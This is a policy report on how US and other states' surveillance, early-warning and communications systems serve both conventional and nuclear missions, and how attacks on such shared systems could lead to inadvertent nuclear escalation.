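# How conventional surveillance systems are entangled with nuclear command and control, and why it matters for adopting AI

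## Surveillance, nuclear command and the meaning of entanglement

Nuclear-conventional entanglement is the overlap between the equipment, networks and forces that a state would use in a nuclear war and those it would use in a conventional one. American early-warning satellites, for example, carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a missile launch. The United States relies on them to warn of a nuclear attack, and has also used them to detect conventional missiles in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April that launch detections go to forces in the field in real time and also to national leaders (Combs, *No one can hear you screen*, 2026).

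A former US Air Force officer describes how such a warning travels in Millennium Post's *Eyes in the sky, radars on the ground*. The satellite sends an alert within seconds of the launch, ground stations relay it to the rest of the missile defence network, and radars then take over the tracking. None of these steps is specific to nuclear weapons. The heat of a rocket motor doesn't show what kind of warhead the missile carries, so the first seconds of a nuclear attack and a conventional one can produce much the same sensor reading.

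### Surveillance as a cycle

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting and analysing information about an adversary's forces and activity. It can be understood as a cycle of five steps. The first is tasking, in which a commander wants to know, for example, whether a missile brigade has left its garrison, and a staff officer assigns a satellite pass or a drone flight to find out. During collection, the satellite or drone gathers the data. Processing turns the raw signal into something a person can use, for instance by correcting an image for the camera's angle or filtering noise out of a radar return. In analysis, someone decides what the objects in the image are and what they mean. An analyst might identify eight launchers where there were twelve last week and conclude that four have probably moved. Dissemination is sending that judgement to the people who need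 it, and their next question starts the cycle again.

Missile warning follows the same steps much faster, with standing orders in place of new tasking. In both cases, the final recipients seldom handle the raw data. They receive a judgement that other people and a good deal of software have shaped. A report can also go to several recipients. The one on the four launchers may go to an air-defence unit, a targeting staff and a headquarters that briefs the president, and the analyst who wrote it may not know which of them will act on it.

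### Nuclear command, control and communications

One of those branches can lead into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support a decision on nuclear use and carry the order. In the United States this is a collection of many parts. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The US Department of Defense sets out five functions for them in its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022):

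- detection, warning and attack characterization, which means noticing a launch, raising the alarm and working out how large the attack is and where it is heading;
- adaptive nuclear planning, or preparing strike options and changing them as the situation changes;
- decision-making conferencing, which puts the president in touch with advisers and commanders;
- receiving and executing presidential orders;
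- enabling the management and direction of forces, so that commanders know the state of their weapons and crews and can move them.

The Pentagon is revising its nuclear-use guidance in 2026, but its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, has said this is not a broad strategy review like the one in 2022, according to a Washington Times report relayed by the Greek outlet Newsbomb.

ISR and NC3 overlap most visibly in the first function, but they also overlap in the second. A strike plan needs targets, and Saltini and colleagues describe nuclear targeting as drawing on geospatial and intelligence databases that planners update with new data. A surveillance product can therefore inform a nuclear decision even if it never served as a warning.

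Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never detonate or be launched without that order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of NC3 modernization for the Federation of American Scientists, calls this the "always/never rule". Specialists call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. Measures that serve one can undermine the other. Locks on weapons guard against unauthorized use, but a lock that fails or a code that does not arrive also stops an authorized launch. Warning sensors pose the same problem, because a low alarm threshold misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, and a false alarm is a step towards a mistaken launch.

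### What counts as entanglement

Entanglement here means an overlap or interaction of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities, so that what happens to one affects the other. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (2019) as the two becoming "dangerously intertwined". This report leaves danger out of the definition so that evidence can determine how dangerous a given overlap is.

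*Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a volume of Russian, Chinese and American views, lists three dimensions of entanglement: delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads; the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces and their support structures; and the threat that conventional weapons pose to nuclear weapons and their command systems. "Support structures" is a broad category, and dividing it gives four forms that are useful for discussing surveillance.

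- Shared systems: one satellite, radar or command post serves both missions. Such a system is "dual-use" in the sense of nuclear and conventional, which has nothing to do with the more familiar sense of civilian and military.
- Shared networks and data: the sensors may be separate, but their reports travel over the same links, pass through the same analysis centre or end up in the same database.
- Dual-capable weapons: Russia's Iskander system, for example, launches short-range missiles that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead.
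- Conventional threats to nuclear forces: Russia keeps strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as ordinary ships and aircraft, so a conventional strike meant for the latter could destroy the former.

Shared systems and shared networks and data are the main subject here because they are how a change to "ordinary" surveillance reaches nuclear decisions. They are also common. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote in 2015 that some NC3 systems are specific to the nuclear mission but most support both nuclear and conventional missions (quoted by Saltini and colleagues). China and Russia disclose far less. Acton thinks both probably rely on at least some dual-use command systems, but this is an inference and therefore weaker evidence than an auditor's finding.

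Much of this entanglement seems to have arisen without anyone wanting it for its own sake. The Russian chapter of the 2017 volume attributes the shared bases to economic and administrative convenience. In the Chinese chapter, Tong Zhao and Li Bin write that China did not mix its nuclear and conventional forces for the purpose of protecting the conventional ones, but is now discovering that the mixture may help protect them and is therefore reluctant to separate the two. Separation would also cost money, because a state that wanted dedicated communications satellites for its nuclear forces would have to buy more satellites.

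### From Posen to Acton

Analysts first thought seriously about the consequences of entanglement in the 1980s, when they were considering a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The American political scientist Barry Posen examined the problem in *Inadvertent Escalation: Conventional War and Nuclear Risks* (1991), which the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, counts among the most important works in the field. As far as Acton can tell, the term "entanglement" originated with the political scientist John Steinbruner in 2000. Steinbruner worried that even a minor conflict in Central Europe could lead to conventional weapons hitting Russian early-warning radars, because the radars would be close to the fighting.

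In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) shifted attention from the front line to dual-use command and intelligence assets in orbit or far from any probable theatre of war. He argued that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten these assets. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gave four reasons why the risk was growing. Anti-satellite, cyber and precision weapons had improved. The American nuclear command system relied more on dual-use equipment, and the Russian and Chinese systems probably did too. Cost-cutting after the Cold War had left the American system with fewer backups. Finally, all three countries were developing conventional war plans that included attacks on an enemy's command and intelligence systems. Acton calls such an attack "incidental" when it is meant to weaken conventional operations but also damages nuclear command.

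A large share of the modern argument thus rests on the work of one analyst, Acton, and on what the United States publishes about itself. Acton acknowledges that public information is too thin to judge how much redundancy the Russian and Chinese systems have lost or gained, and that he has not researched other pairs of nuclear-armed states. Zhao and Li judge the risks real and growing, but think China's policy choices make them somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe. They also report suspicion among Chinese experts that the American emphasis on escalation is meant to discredit China's military modernization.

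### Three kinds of escalation

Nuclear escalation is the growth of a conventional conflict into a nuclear one. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), follows the usual division into three kinds. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not expect the result, probably because it misjudged and crossed one of its rival's thresholds. It is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorized action.

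An early-warning satellite can be involved in deliberate, inadvertent or accidental escalation. Escalation is deliberate if a state blinds the satellite to prepare a nuclear strike. It is inadvertent if the state only wants to get conventional missiles past a regional defence, but the other side takes the blinding for the start of a nuclear attack. It is accidental if nobody touches the satellite and a state responds to a false report caused by a fault in the warning system. These categories are not entirely separate, since a leader who fires on a false warning acts deliberately, but on mistaken information.

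Most of the worry about entanglement is that it could cause inadvertent escalation, but strategists disagree about whether such escalation is plausible. According to Acton and colleagues, many Russian strategists see war as a tool that leaders use rationally, and so expect any escalation to be deliberate. If they are right, entanglement matters much less, because a leader who does not want a nuclear war will not start one over a damaged satellite. The volume's Russian contributors reject their colleagues' view. They point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which neither side wanted war and, on their reading, luck prevented it. Acton adds that disbelief in inadvertent escalation makes it more likely, because leaders who think it improbable take fewer precautions in peacetime and are more inclined in wartime to assume the worst about an ambiguous event.

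### Waiting or launching

How much this matters depends on what a state plans to do with a warning. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A state gets it by hiding or protecting enough of its weapons and keeping command links that will survive. Leaders who trust this capability can wait to see whether the warning was true.

The other course is launch under attack, in which the state fires after its sensors detect an incoming attack but before the warheads land. It appeals to states that fear counterforce attacks, which target nuclear weapons and their command systems, because weapons that have already been launched cannot be destroyed in their silos. But an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and in that time people must detect the attack, assess it, confer, decide and transmit an order. The leader must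 also decide using only the output of the warning system, whereas a leader who rides out an attack has the evidence of actual explosions.

The United States and Russia both have launch-under-attack plans, and in 2019 Acton saw signs that China was considering the same posture, more likely for use in a crisis than day to day. He argues that attacks on shared systems would carry less risk of escalation if Washington or Moscow relied less on such plans or gave them up. The danger of entanglement therefore comes partly from nuclear doctrine and partly from the shared systems themselves.

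### Machine learning, autonomy and older automation

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. A programmer building a rule-based launch detector might tell it to raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a set brightness for a set number of seconds. To build one with machine learning, engineers collect many recordings that people have labelled as, for example, launches, forest fires or sunlight on clouds, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained model may separate launches from fires better than any rule a person could write, but it is harder to inspect because no line of code states why a given flash counted as a launch.

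Autonomy is distinct from AI, and is the extent to which a system carries out a function without a human acting on or approving each step. A smoke alarm follows a simple rule with complete autonomy, while a sophisticated learned model may only suggest a label that an analyst accepts or rejects. Much discussion of military AI confuses AI with autonomy. This matters for policy because a limit on autonomy would not restrict the labelling model, even if its suggestions were badly wrong.

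Warning systems have long used older forms of automation. The United States began work on the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computerized air-defence network, in the early 1950s, and designed its first ballistic missile warning radars in the mid-1950s. In 1979 an error with a training tape at the North American Aerospace Defense Command produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another. Hays recounts that both false warnings pushed nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. Neither involved machine learning. The Department of Defense's guidance came to call for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, to confirm the same event. Critics of machine learning in warning therefore have to show that it adds to a problem that already existed, while supporters have to take into account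 the safeguards that people built around the older machines.

### Where the nuclear system ends

Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three areas where military AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation: NC3, the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and non-nuclear applications. They concentrate on the last because of entanglement. But this division works only if one can tell which applications are non-nuclear. Does a surveillance system become part of the nuclear system because it informs nuclear decisions?

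One could define NC3 by purpose and ownership, so that it includes only systems that the state built for the nuclear mission or formally lists as part of NC3. This test is clear, and it excludes most ISR. One could also define NC3 by function, so that it includes anything that contributes to detecting and characterizing an attack, regardless of which budget funds it. The two definitions agree on early-warning satellites but have differed on other systems for decades. For example, Hays notes that nobody ever clearly defined the boundary between NC3 and the satellites that the United States used to verify arms control treaties.

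American policy already contains a version of this problem. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Executing a decision is fairly well defined, but every step of the ISR cycle can help inform one. A satellite's alert plainly informs the decision. Software that sorts drone images for an army headquarters perhaps does too, if one of its labels ends up, several reports later, in a presidential briefing. The people who buy and test that software have little reason to treat it as a nuclear system.

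## Which surveillance and warning systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions

In September 2011, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, issued an instruction that is the most detailed public account of how the United States detects a missile launch and warns of it. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Peter Hayes (2026), reviewed the 111-page copy in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since, and much of the equipment is newer, but Hayes thinks the main features of the warning system's design still hold.

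STRATCOM describes two warning systems that draw on the same satellites. The strategic one, called Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment, warns the president and other national leaders. The Theater Event System warns forces in a particular region, such as the Middle East, of shorter-range missiles. The theatre system is not formally part of the strategic one, although STRATCOM acknowledges that they share some components.

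The same satellites serve regional and strategic missile warning, which have opposite tolerances for error. A short-range missile can land within minutes, and an air-defence crew would rather take cover needlessly than too late. Regional commanders therefore adopted a policy called "assured warning", under which operators report as fast as they can and accept more false reports. In strategic warning, where a false alarm to the president could be catastrophic, STRATCOM sees "little room for error" and wants every report to be unambiguous. Hayes finds this demand unrealistic because information in a real crisis is usually degraded.

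### One launch, step by step

If a missile rises from a site in Asia, infrared satellites detect the heat of its motor before anyone knows where it is going. Operators and software must first distinguish that heat from the background, including the aurora and the sun's glare. They can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but STRATCOM concedes that they can never eliminate false detections. For theatre warning, STRATCOM wants two satellites to view the plume from different angles, in "stereo", so that the system can locate the missile in three dimensions.

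Conventional forces receive the data at this first step. In 2011 the US military had ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received the signal directly from the satellites, without waiting for a headquarters in the United States. These stations could send warnings directly over Link 16, the data network that American and allied aircraft, ships and air-defence units use to share what they detect.

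The satellite's signal also travels through relay stations, one of them near Menwith Hill in England, to the Mission Control Station at Buckley in Colorado. Computers and crews there combine the sensor data into event reports. The station then releases theatre data over one network and strategic data over another. The same building therefore sends reports to regional commanders, missile-defence units and allies as well as to the strategic warning centres.

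STRATCOM's list of expected errors in this sorting includes "event mistyping", such as reporting a theatre missile as an event for the wider early-warning system, or the reverse. The type matters because it prompts different actions at the regional and strategic levels. Operators can correct a report as more data comes in, but by then the first version may have reached many people.

For every ballistic missile launch, a theatre warning unit also opens a voice conference and reports the country of launch, whether there is one missile or several and, if the region's procedures require it, which areas are at risk. The Missile Warning Center hears the report at the same time as theatre users and must determine whether the event is real. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions to release a warning message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis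 or a war, when a mistaken message would be most dangerous, the site's commander may reduce this to one action, which removes the check against accidental release.

Once the missile has climbed high enough for a ground radar to detect it, the radar can confirm the launch and measure the missile's path. The Pentagon's guidance asks for this confirmation by a second physical principle, which specialists call "dual phenomenology". STRATCOM uses the term in the released instruction, although Hays writes that it does not occur in unclassified government documents.

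It is unclear how strict the two-sensor rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat, but Hays thinks infrared detection alone might be enough to wake the president. Both could be right about different kinds of alert. Radar also can't confirm every threat. Under the instruction, the radar network rates as "green" even if it covers only 75 per cent of the threat area, and Hays points out that the United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. A warning of an attack from the south might therefore reach the later steps with weaker radar evidence, or none.

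The conventional users at the radar step are missile-defence units and the people who monitor objects in orbit, and they all use the same radars. Missile-defence units need precise tracks to aim their interceptors.

Next, staff at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, combine the sensor reports with information from other sources to judge what the event means, and make a recommendation. NORAD's commander then assesses only whether North America is under attack. If the missile is heading for American forces or allies elsewhere, the regional commander reports on it, and STRATCOM takes over if a regional command cannot do so. Those who receive the strategic system's output include the president, the defense secretary, the Canadian government, a British space operations centre and the regional commanders who would run any conventional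 war.

If the threat still looks real, the officers convene a series of secure conferences. According to Hays, the first ones evaluate the warning, a "missile attack conference" then brings in the president to consider a response, and a last one oversees the sending of orders. The president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and STRATCOM take part, along with the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The center is a shared system, since its staff manage both conventional and nuclear forces. An intercontinental missile allows half an hour or less for all of this, and a missile from a nearby submarine could allow only a few minutes.

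Nearly all launches drop out of the assessment process long before this point. Hayes cites a 1985 thesis by Barbara Marsh of the Naval Postgraduate School, who counted the conferences of that period. Routine conferences had more than doubled since the late 1970s and those that evaluated possible threats had quadrupled, yet only six events had led to a full threat assessment conference. No comparable figures for today are public. Hayes reports that the crew at Buckley may see between six and 20 missiles in a quiet shift, while combatants in recent wars, including the one with Iran, may fire hundreds in a day.

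### The shared parts and what is replacing them

Until the mid-1980s the United States used its infrared satellites exclusively to detect nuclear-armed missiles, according to a passage by Acton that The National Interest quotes in *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. It later used them for conventional missions too, and by 2011 STRATCOM's usual benchmark for the smallest theatre missile they had to detect was the Scud-B, a short-range Soviet design that many armies have owned.

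The instruction covers two generations of these satellites, the Defense Support Program, which began in 1970, and the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). A third, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, is coming. Saltini and colleagues wrote in July 2025 as if it were already operating, but six months later Hays described it as part of a modernization still in progress. In April 2025 the Space Force accepted a new mobile ground system for SBIRS, which should continue to deliver warnings if an enemy destroys the fixed sites. It is also rebuilding the main ground software under the FORGE programme, which will combine data from more networks than the old system.

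The larger change since 2011 is in low orbit. The older warning satellites are few, expensive and very far from the Earth. The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon body that buys large numbers of smaller satellites, is adding a "Tracking Layer" that flies much lower. The Missile Defense Agency has contributed a sensor for following hypersonic missiles, which are hard for older systems to track because they manoeuvre. Missile defences need such tracks, so these satellites have an obvious conventional use, but their nuclear role is less settled. SBIRS is certified for nuclear command, meaning it has passed a formal, largely classified process meant to rule out ambiguity and hidden faults. Hays warns that the United States is deploying distributed satellites, which may contribute to nuclear warning, faster than it can work out how to certify them.

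Dual-use systems are easy to overcount, because an early-warning radar can have several missions without serving both nuclear and conventional ones. In 2011 STRATCOM listed upgraded radars at Thule in Greenland (now Pituffik), Beale in California and Fylingdales in northern England. They warn of attacks on North America, provide tracks for missile defence and watch objects in space. Two older radars, at Clear in Alaska and on Cape Cod, combined warning with space surveillance, as did another in North Dakota. The missile-defence role is hardly conventional, because any intercontinental missile fired at an American city would probably carry a nuclear warhead.

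Acton (2019) judged that Fylingdales was the only American early-warning radar likely to play a significant part in defence against non-nuclear ballistic missiles, though others would gain such a role if Russia or China built longer-range conventional missiles. The remaining radars serve both missions mainly through space surveillance, which matters in conventional war because armed forces depend on satellites. In a paper for STRATCOM on the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, Peczeli and Bahney (2021) count missile early warning among the shared command systems, but include space surveillance only as "potentially" shared.

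Conventional sensors can also inform nuclear warning. Army and Navy radars built for regional missile defence contribute tracks to the warning network. Saltini and colleagues write that senior officers might also cross-check an alert against data from the E-3 Sentry, an aircraft that monitors airspace for conventional forces. It is not publicly known how much weight that data would carry in a nuclear decision.

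Communications satellites are the clearest case of one system serving both missions. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites provide jam-resistant links and are certified to carry nuclear orders, but Hays notes that conventional forces use them most. Evolved Strategic Satcom is due to replace them for nuclear command by the 2030s. Global Positioning System satellites, a less familiar example, guide conventional weapons and also carry most of the sensors the United States uses to detect nuclear explosions anywhere on Earth.

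Finally, analysts and intelligence databases serve both missions. STRATCOM defines strategic warning as notice that an enemy may be about to start hostilities, which could arrive minutes, hours or days beforehand and would probably come from intelligence sources. A satellite detects a missile only after launch, while the analysts who follow an enemy's launchers and bombers for conventional commanders may notice preparations days earlier. Saltini and colleagues write that after a launch, software compares the missile tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether the alert is genuine. Earlier analysis may thus affect how officers read a new alert. This overlap is probably the least visible, since nobody publishes a list of the databases or their users.

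### Linking every sensor to every commander

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's programme to connect sensors and commanders across all the American armed services and, where possible, with allies. Each service is building its own version, and the aim is for data from any sensor to reach whichever unit can best use it. For example, a destroyer's radar might track a missile that an army battery then shoots down without detecting it on its own radar.

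The Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with its joint network. This is one of five lines of effort in the public summary of the strategy, released in March 2022 when the programme was still called JADC2. Three of the others concern data, people and technology, and the fourth concerns sharing information with partners. The summary states the goal in general terms and doesn't give a technical design, so it is good evidence of intent but weak evidence of what has actually been connected.

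Hays describes a possible future for missile defence in which AI-assisted software would share out tracking tasks among Navy ships, Army radars, space sensors and the large early-warning radars. The radar that confirms a nuclear attack would then be part of a network also used to fight regional battles. He expects this to speed up detection and reduce false alarms, and he may well be right, since more sensors would observe each missile.

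*Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024), a brief for the Atlantic Council, criticizes the services for focusing on their own versions of CJADC2 while nuclear command gets less attention. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that further progress on CJADC2 depended on a comprehensive framework for the programme, which suggests that the network is still far from the seamless one the Pentagon plans.

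Hayes's more basic worry is that a regional event could now spread through the warning system within seconds. He recalls that specialists in the 1980s took some comfort from the loose links between regional commands, because an error in one region would fade before it reached the rest of the system. He has the impression that warning is now much more centralised. The shared satellites and control station described in the instruction support his view, but the instruction also provides for separate networks, human checks and strict control over changes to the system. Whether CJADC2 weakens those barriers will depend on design choices that are not public.

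### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

There is nothing like the STRATCOM instruction for the other nuclear-armed states. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian command system as vast, decades old and, like the American one, made up of hundreds of linked parts. Russia places missile warning, space surveillance and much of its air defence in a single service, the Aerospace Forces. These missions probably share communications and staff as a result, but their shared organisation doesn't show which sensors inform which decisions.

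China's system is simpler and has less Cold War equipment to replace, so China can introduce modern technology faster. This could either reduce or increase sharing between nuclear and conventional functions, because a state building a new network can separate the two or save money by putting both on the same equipment.

Acton's analysis suggests that Russian and Chinese warning sensors were less entangled in 2019 than American ones. Because of technology and geography, Russia's and China's early-warning radars could generally not detect the non-nuclear weapons that the United States then had, but they could track many American satellites, which is a potential conventional use. The two countries' early-warning satellites may have played no part in conventional operations. Acton expected this to change if the United States fielded non-nuclear boost-glide weapons, which a rocket accelerates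 before they glide at high speed through the atmosphere. Warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect the launch of such weapons, so they would then have a conventional use whether or not Russia or China had planned one.

One state can entangle another state's systems by changing its own weapons. Even a complete inventory of Russian or Chinese equipment would not show this, because the equipment may stay the same while its use in war changes.

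India and Pakistan have smaller and more centralised command arrangements. Political and military leaders share authority in India's Nuclear Command Authority, which has a political council under the prime minister and an executive council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under the prime minister, and its Strategic Plans Division runs nuclear affairs day to day. Saltini and colleagues note that both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centres and have less infrastructure than the larger powers, which raises concern about single points of failure. These facts don't show which sensors inform the commanders, so it is only a guess that a state with few radars and communication links would use them for both conventional and nuclear missions.

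| System | Conventional role | Nuclear role | How firmly the overlap is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| US infrared satellites (Defense Support Program, SBIRS) | Warn forces in a region; cue missile defences | First detection of a missile attack | Firmly, in STRATCOM's own instruction |
| US low-orbit Tracking Layer | Follow missiles, including hypersonic ones, for missile defence | Possible extra source for nuclear warning | Conventional role clear; nuclear role unsettled, according to Hays |
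| Fylingdales radar | Help defend against regional missiles; watch space | Confirm an attack on North America | Firmly for the several missions; the conventional defence role is Acton's judgement |
| Other large US warning radars | Mainly space surveillance | Confirm an attack on North America | Firmly for the missions; their importance in conventional war is less certain |
| AEHF communications satellites | Most of their everyday traffic | Carry nuclear orders | Firmly |
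| GPS satellites | Navigation; weapon guidance | Carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions | Firmly |
| National Military Command Center | Manage conventional forces | Host conferences; send nuclear orders | Firmly |
| US intelligence analysts and databases | Locate enemy forces | Strategic warning; checking alerts; nuclear targeting | In outline only; the specific links are classified |
| Russian and Chinese warning satellites | Could detect boost-glide weapons | Warn of a nuclear attack | Acton's inference from technology |
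| Russian and Chinese warning radars | Can track US satellites | Warn of a nuclear attack | Capability judged by Acton; actual wartime use unknown |
| Indian and Pakistani sensors | Not publicly established | Not publicly established | Hardly at all |

The entries for the United States are more certain because it publishes more about its systems, so the table does not reliably show which country's systems are the most entangled.

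### Why states share systems

Physics partly explains why these systems serve both missions. A satellite that monitors a large part of the globe for the heat of rocket motors will detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. A government that already has this information would find it hard to justify withholding it from soldiers under fire, or paying for a second fleet of satellites to watch the same places for nuclear launches alone.

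Cost matters even more for communications, because the nuclear mission needs very little capacity on an ordinary day, but that capacity must survive the worst conditions. A satellite reserved for nuclear orders would be idle most of the time. AEHF carries heavy conventional traffic, as one would expect when a state buys such an expensive system and then looks for ways to use it.

Sharing can also improve the data. Two satellites locate a missile better than one, and a radar can correct an infrared error. Frequent conventional launches also give crews and equipment constant practice, whereas a system that watched only for nuclear attack would ideally never have a real case to learn from. STRATCOM evaluated the theatre system against ten measures, most likely including how long a report took to arrive and how much warning time remained before impact, and used the results to improve performance.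 But practice with short-range missiles in a regional war may not prepare a crew for a large attack over the Arctic.

Another reason is resilience, because more sensors and routes give commanders more to fall back on. The strategic system sends the same report over a fast everyday path, which is not built to survive an attack, and a slower, hardened path. A computer at the receiving end deletes the duplicate. The extra routes help only if they fail independently, and a shared control station or shared software can make them fail together.

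Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, also make a strategic case for sharing, arguing that dual-use systems may contribute to deterrence. An enemy that fears a nuclear response may leave a shared satellite alone. Whether this supposed benefit outweighs the danger depends on how attacks on such systems could instead lead to escalation.

Governments do not necessarily weigh these reasons before deciding whether to combine nuclear and conventional missions. Between 2017 and 2019 the US Air Force made a series of decisions that would partly separate its satellites for nuclear missions from those for non-nuclear missions. *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (Wilson and Rumbaugh, 2023) attributes this change more to procurement reforms and bureaucratic dynamics than to a strategic choice by Pentagon leaders. A programme office that wants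 to save money or speed up delivery may determine how entangled a nuclear force is without discussing escalation.

### Spreading nuclear functions over hundreds of satellites

General John Hyten, when he commanded STRATCOM, called the SBIRS satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". An enemy that destroyed a handful of them could remove much of America's first warning. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, has argued for spreading nuclear command over many satellites by asking how many an enemy would have to shoot down to disable it if there were 400. Hays and Mineiro quote his question at the start of their brief.

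Presumably a great many satellites serve both conventional and nuclear missions, and having so many is an advantage. Losing ten satellites out of 400 in a conventional battle might hardly affect nuclear warning or communications, whereas losing two large ones might affect them noticeably. An enemy would gain less from a surprise attack in space, and American leaders would have less reason to fear that damage to one satellite was the first step towards losing the whole system. On this view, a state can be safer even if it mixes its conventional and nuclear missions more.

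But the comparison holds only if the enemy shoots satellites down one at a time. An attack on the software or ground stations that serve all 400 could disable many at once. A large constellation also gives an enemy a strong conventional reason to attack all of it, because it helps aim weapons and guide interceptors. If nuclear functions run through the same satellites, an enemy cannot attack the conventional network without also attacking nuclear command.

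In their Atlantic Council brief, Hays and Mineiro object on different grounds. They fear that the organisations now buying satellites in bulk do not prioritise nuclear requirements. Several bodies are responsible for important parts of the nuclear system, and the new architecture is to include commercial and foreign satellites as well as the government's own. Hays and Mineiro accept that this hybrid approach has clear benefits for most military missions, but doubt that it is best for nuclear command, where almost no failure is tolerable.

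Snyder and Blanc (2023), researchers at the RAND Corporation, argue in *Unraveling Entanglement* that warnings about mixing conventional and nuclear command systems are overstated and that the risks are manageable. They still want designers to make sure that the system meets the needs of every level of conflict, from peacetime to general nuclear war. They also want the military to study how the system would degrade under attack and to tell leaders in advance what to expect. Briefing leaders this way is directly relevant to large satellite constellations, because a president who knows that the network will lose satellites early in a conventional war is less likely to read each loss as preparation for a nuclear strike.

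Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what an enemy would attack. Having many satellites helps a great deal if the main threat is a missile aimed at one of them. It helps much less against a cyberattack or a strike on the ground stations, where it matters more whether nuclear users have another route. Both threats exist, and Hays lists them among the dangers to the current system, so a large constellation with a single ground network would solve only part of the problem.

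For now, the United States is partly separating nuclear and conventional missions in satellite communications, with one programme for strategic links and another for protected conventional ones. In missile warning, it is bringing the missions closer together, as low-orbit satellites designed largely for missile defence join those that watch for nuclear attack. Hays asks how officers should weigh data from these uncertified sensors when it conflicts with data from certified ones. In a crisis, they would have to decide within minutes, and missile-defence crews would already have the low-orbit track on their screens.

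## How attacks on shared systems can lead to nuclear escalation

Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe, and American missile defences keep shooting down Russia's conventional missiles. Russia could help its missiles get through by blinding the infrared satellites that alert those defences, which would almost certainly kill nobody. But officers in Washington rely on the same satellites for nuclear warning, and they would have to decide quickly what losing them meant.

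*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) builds a three-step argument on cases like this one. First, a state at war incidentally attacks a dual-use system. Second, the enemy sees the damage to its nuclear command but has to guess why it was attacked, and may worry about the capabilities it has lost, whatever the reason. Third, the enemy responds in a way that brings nuclear war closer. The argument depends on all three steps, and its critics disagree about which is weak.

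### Why a state would attack a shared system

Each of the four trends that Acton blames for the growing risk makes such an attack more likely or more harmful.

Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, points out that during the Cold War a state generally needed nuclear weapons to attack its enemy's command and warning systems. Now it can try using cyber operations, precise conventional missiles or anti-satellite weapons. Command aircraft are still the hardest communications links to attack, but Acton thinks long-range hypersonic interceptors could eventually threaten them too.

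The American system has also become easier to damage. In 2018 Acton wrote that, once older equipment retired, the United States would depend on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground sites and aircraft as backup. General William Shelton, then a senior US space commander, acknowledged in 2014 that losing a single warning satellite could end continuous coverage of all possible enemy launch sites. The low-orbit satellites the Pentagon is now adding may make these numbers out of date, but only if officers are willing to rely on them for nuclear warning. Digital equipment is another weakness because an intruder may be able to tamper with it remotely.

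When a system serves both nuclear and conventional purposes, an enemy has a reason to attack it in a conventional war. A radar that could only warn of nuclear missiles would be a pointless target in such a war. But Russia's warning radars can also help it target American satellites, and Chinese air-defence radars protect both nuclear and conventional forces.

States that have a reason to attack shared systems may also plan to do so. When Acton wrote in 2019, the United States had few troops in and around the Baltic states and planned to reinforce them quickly if Russia attacked. He expected it to buy time for those reinforcements by striking deep inside Russia, including at command systems. Stationing more troops there in advance would reduce the need for such strikes, although Moscow would certainly find the troops provocative. Some Chinese strategists advocate attacking American early-warning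 satellites in a conventional war.

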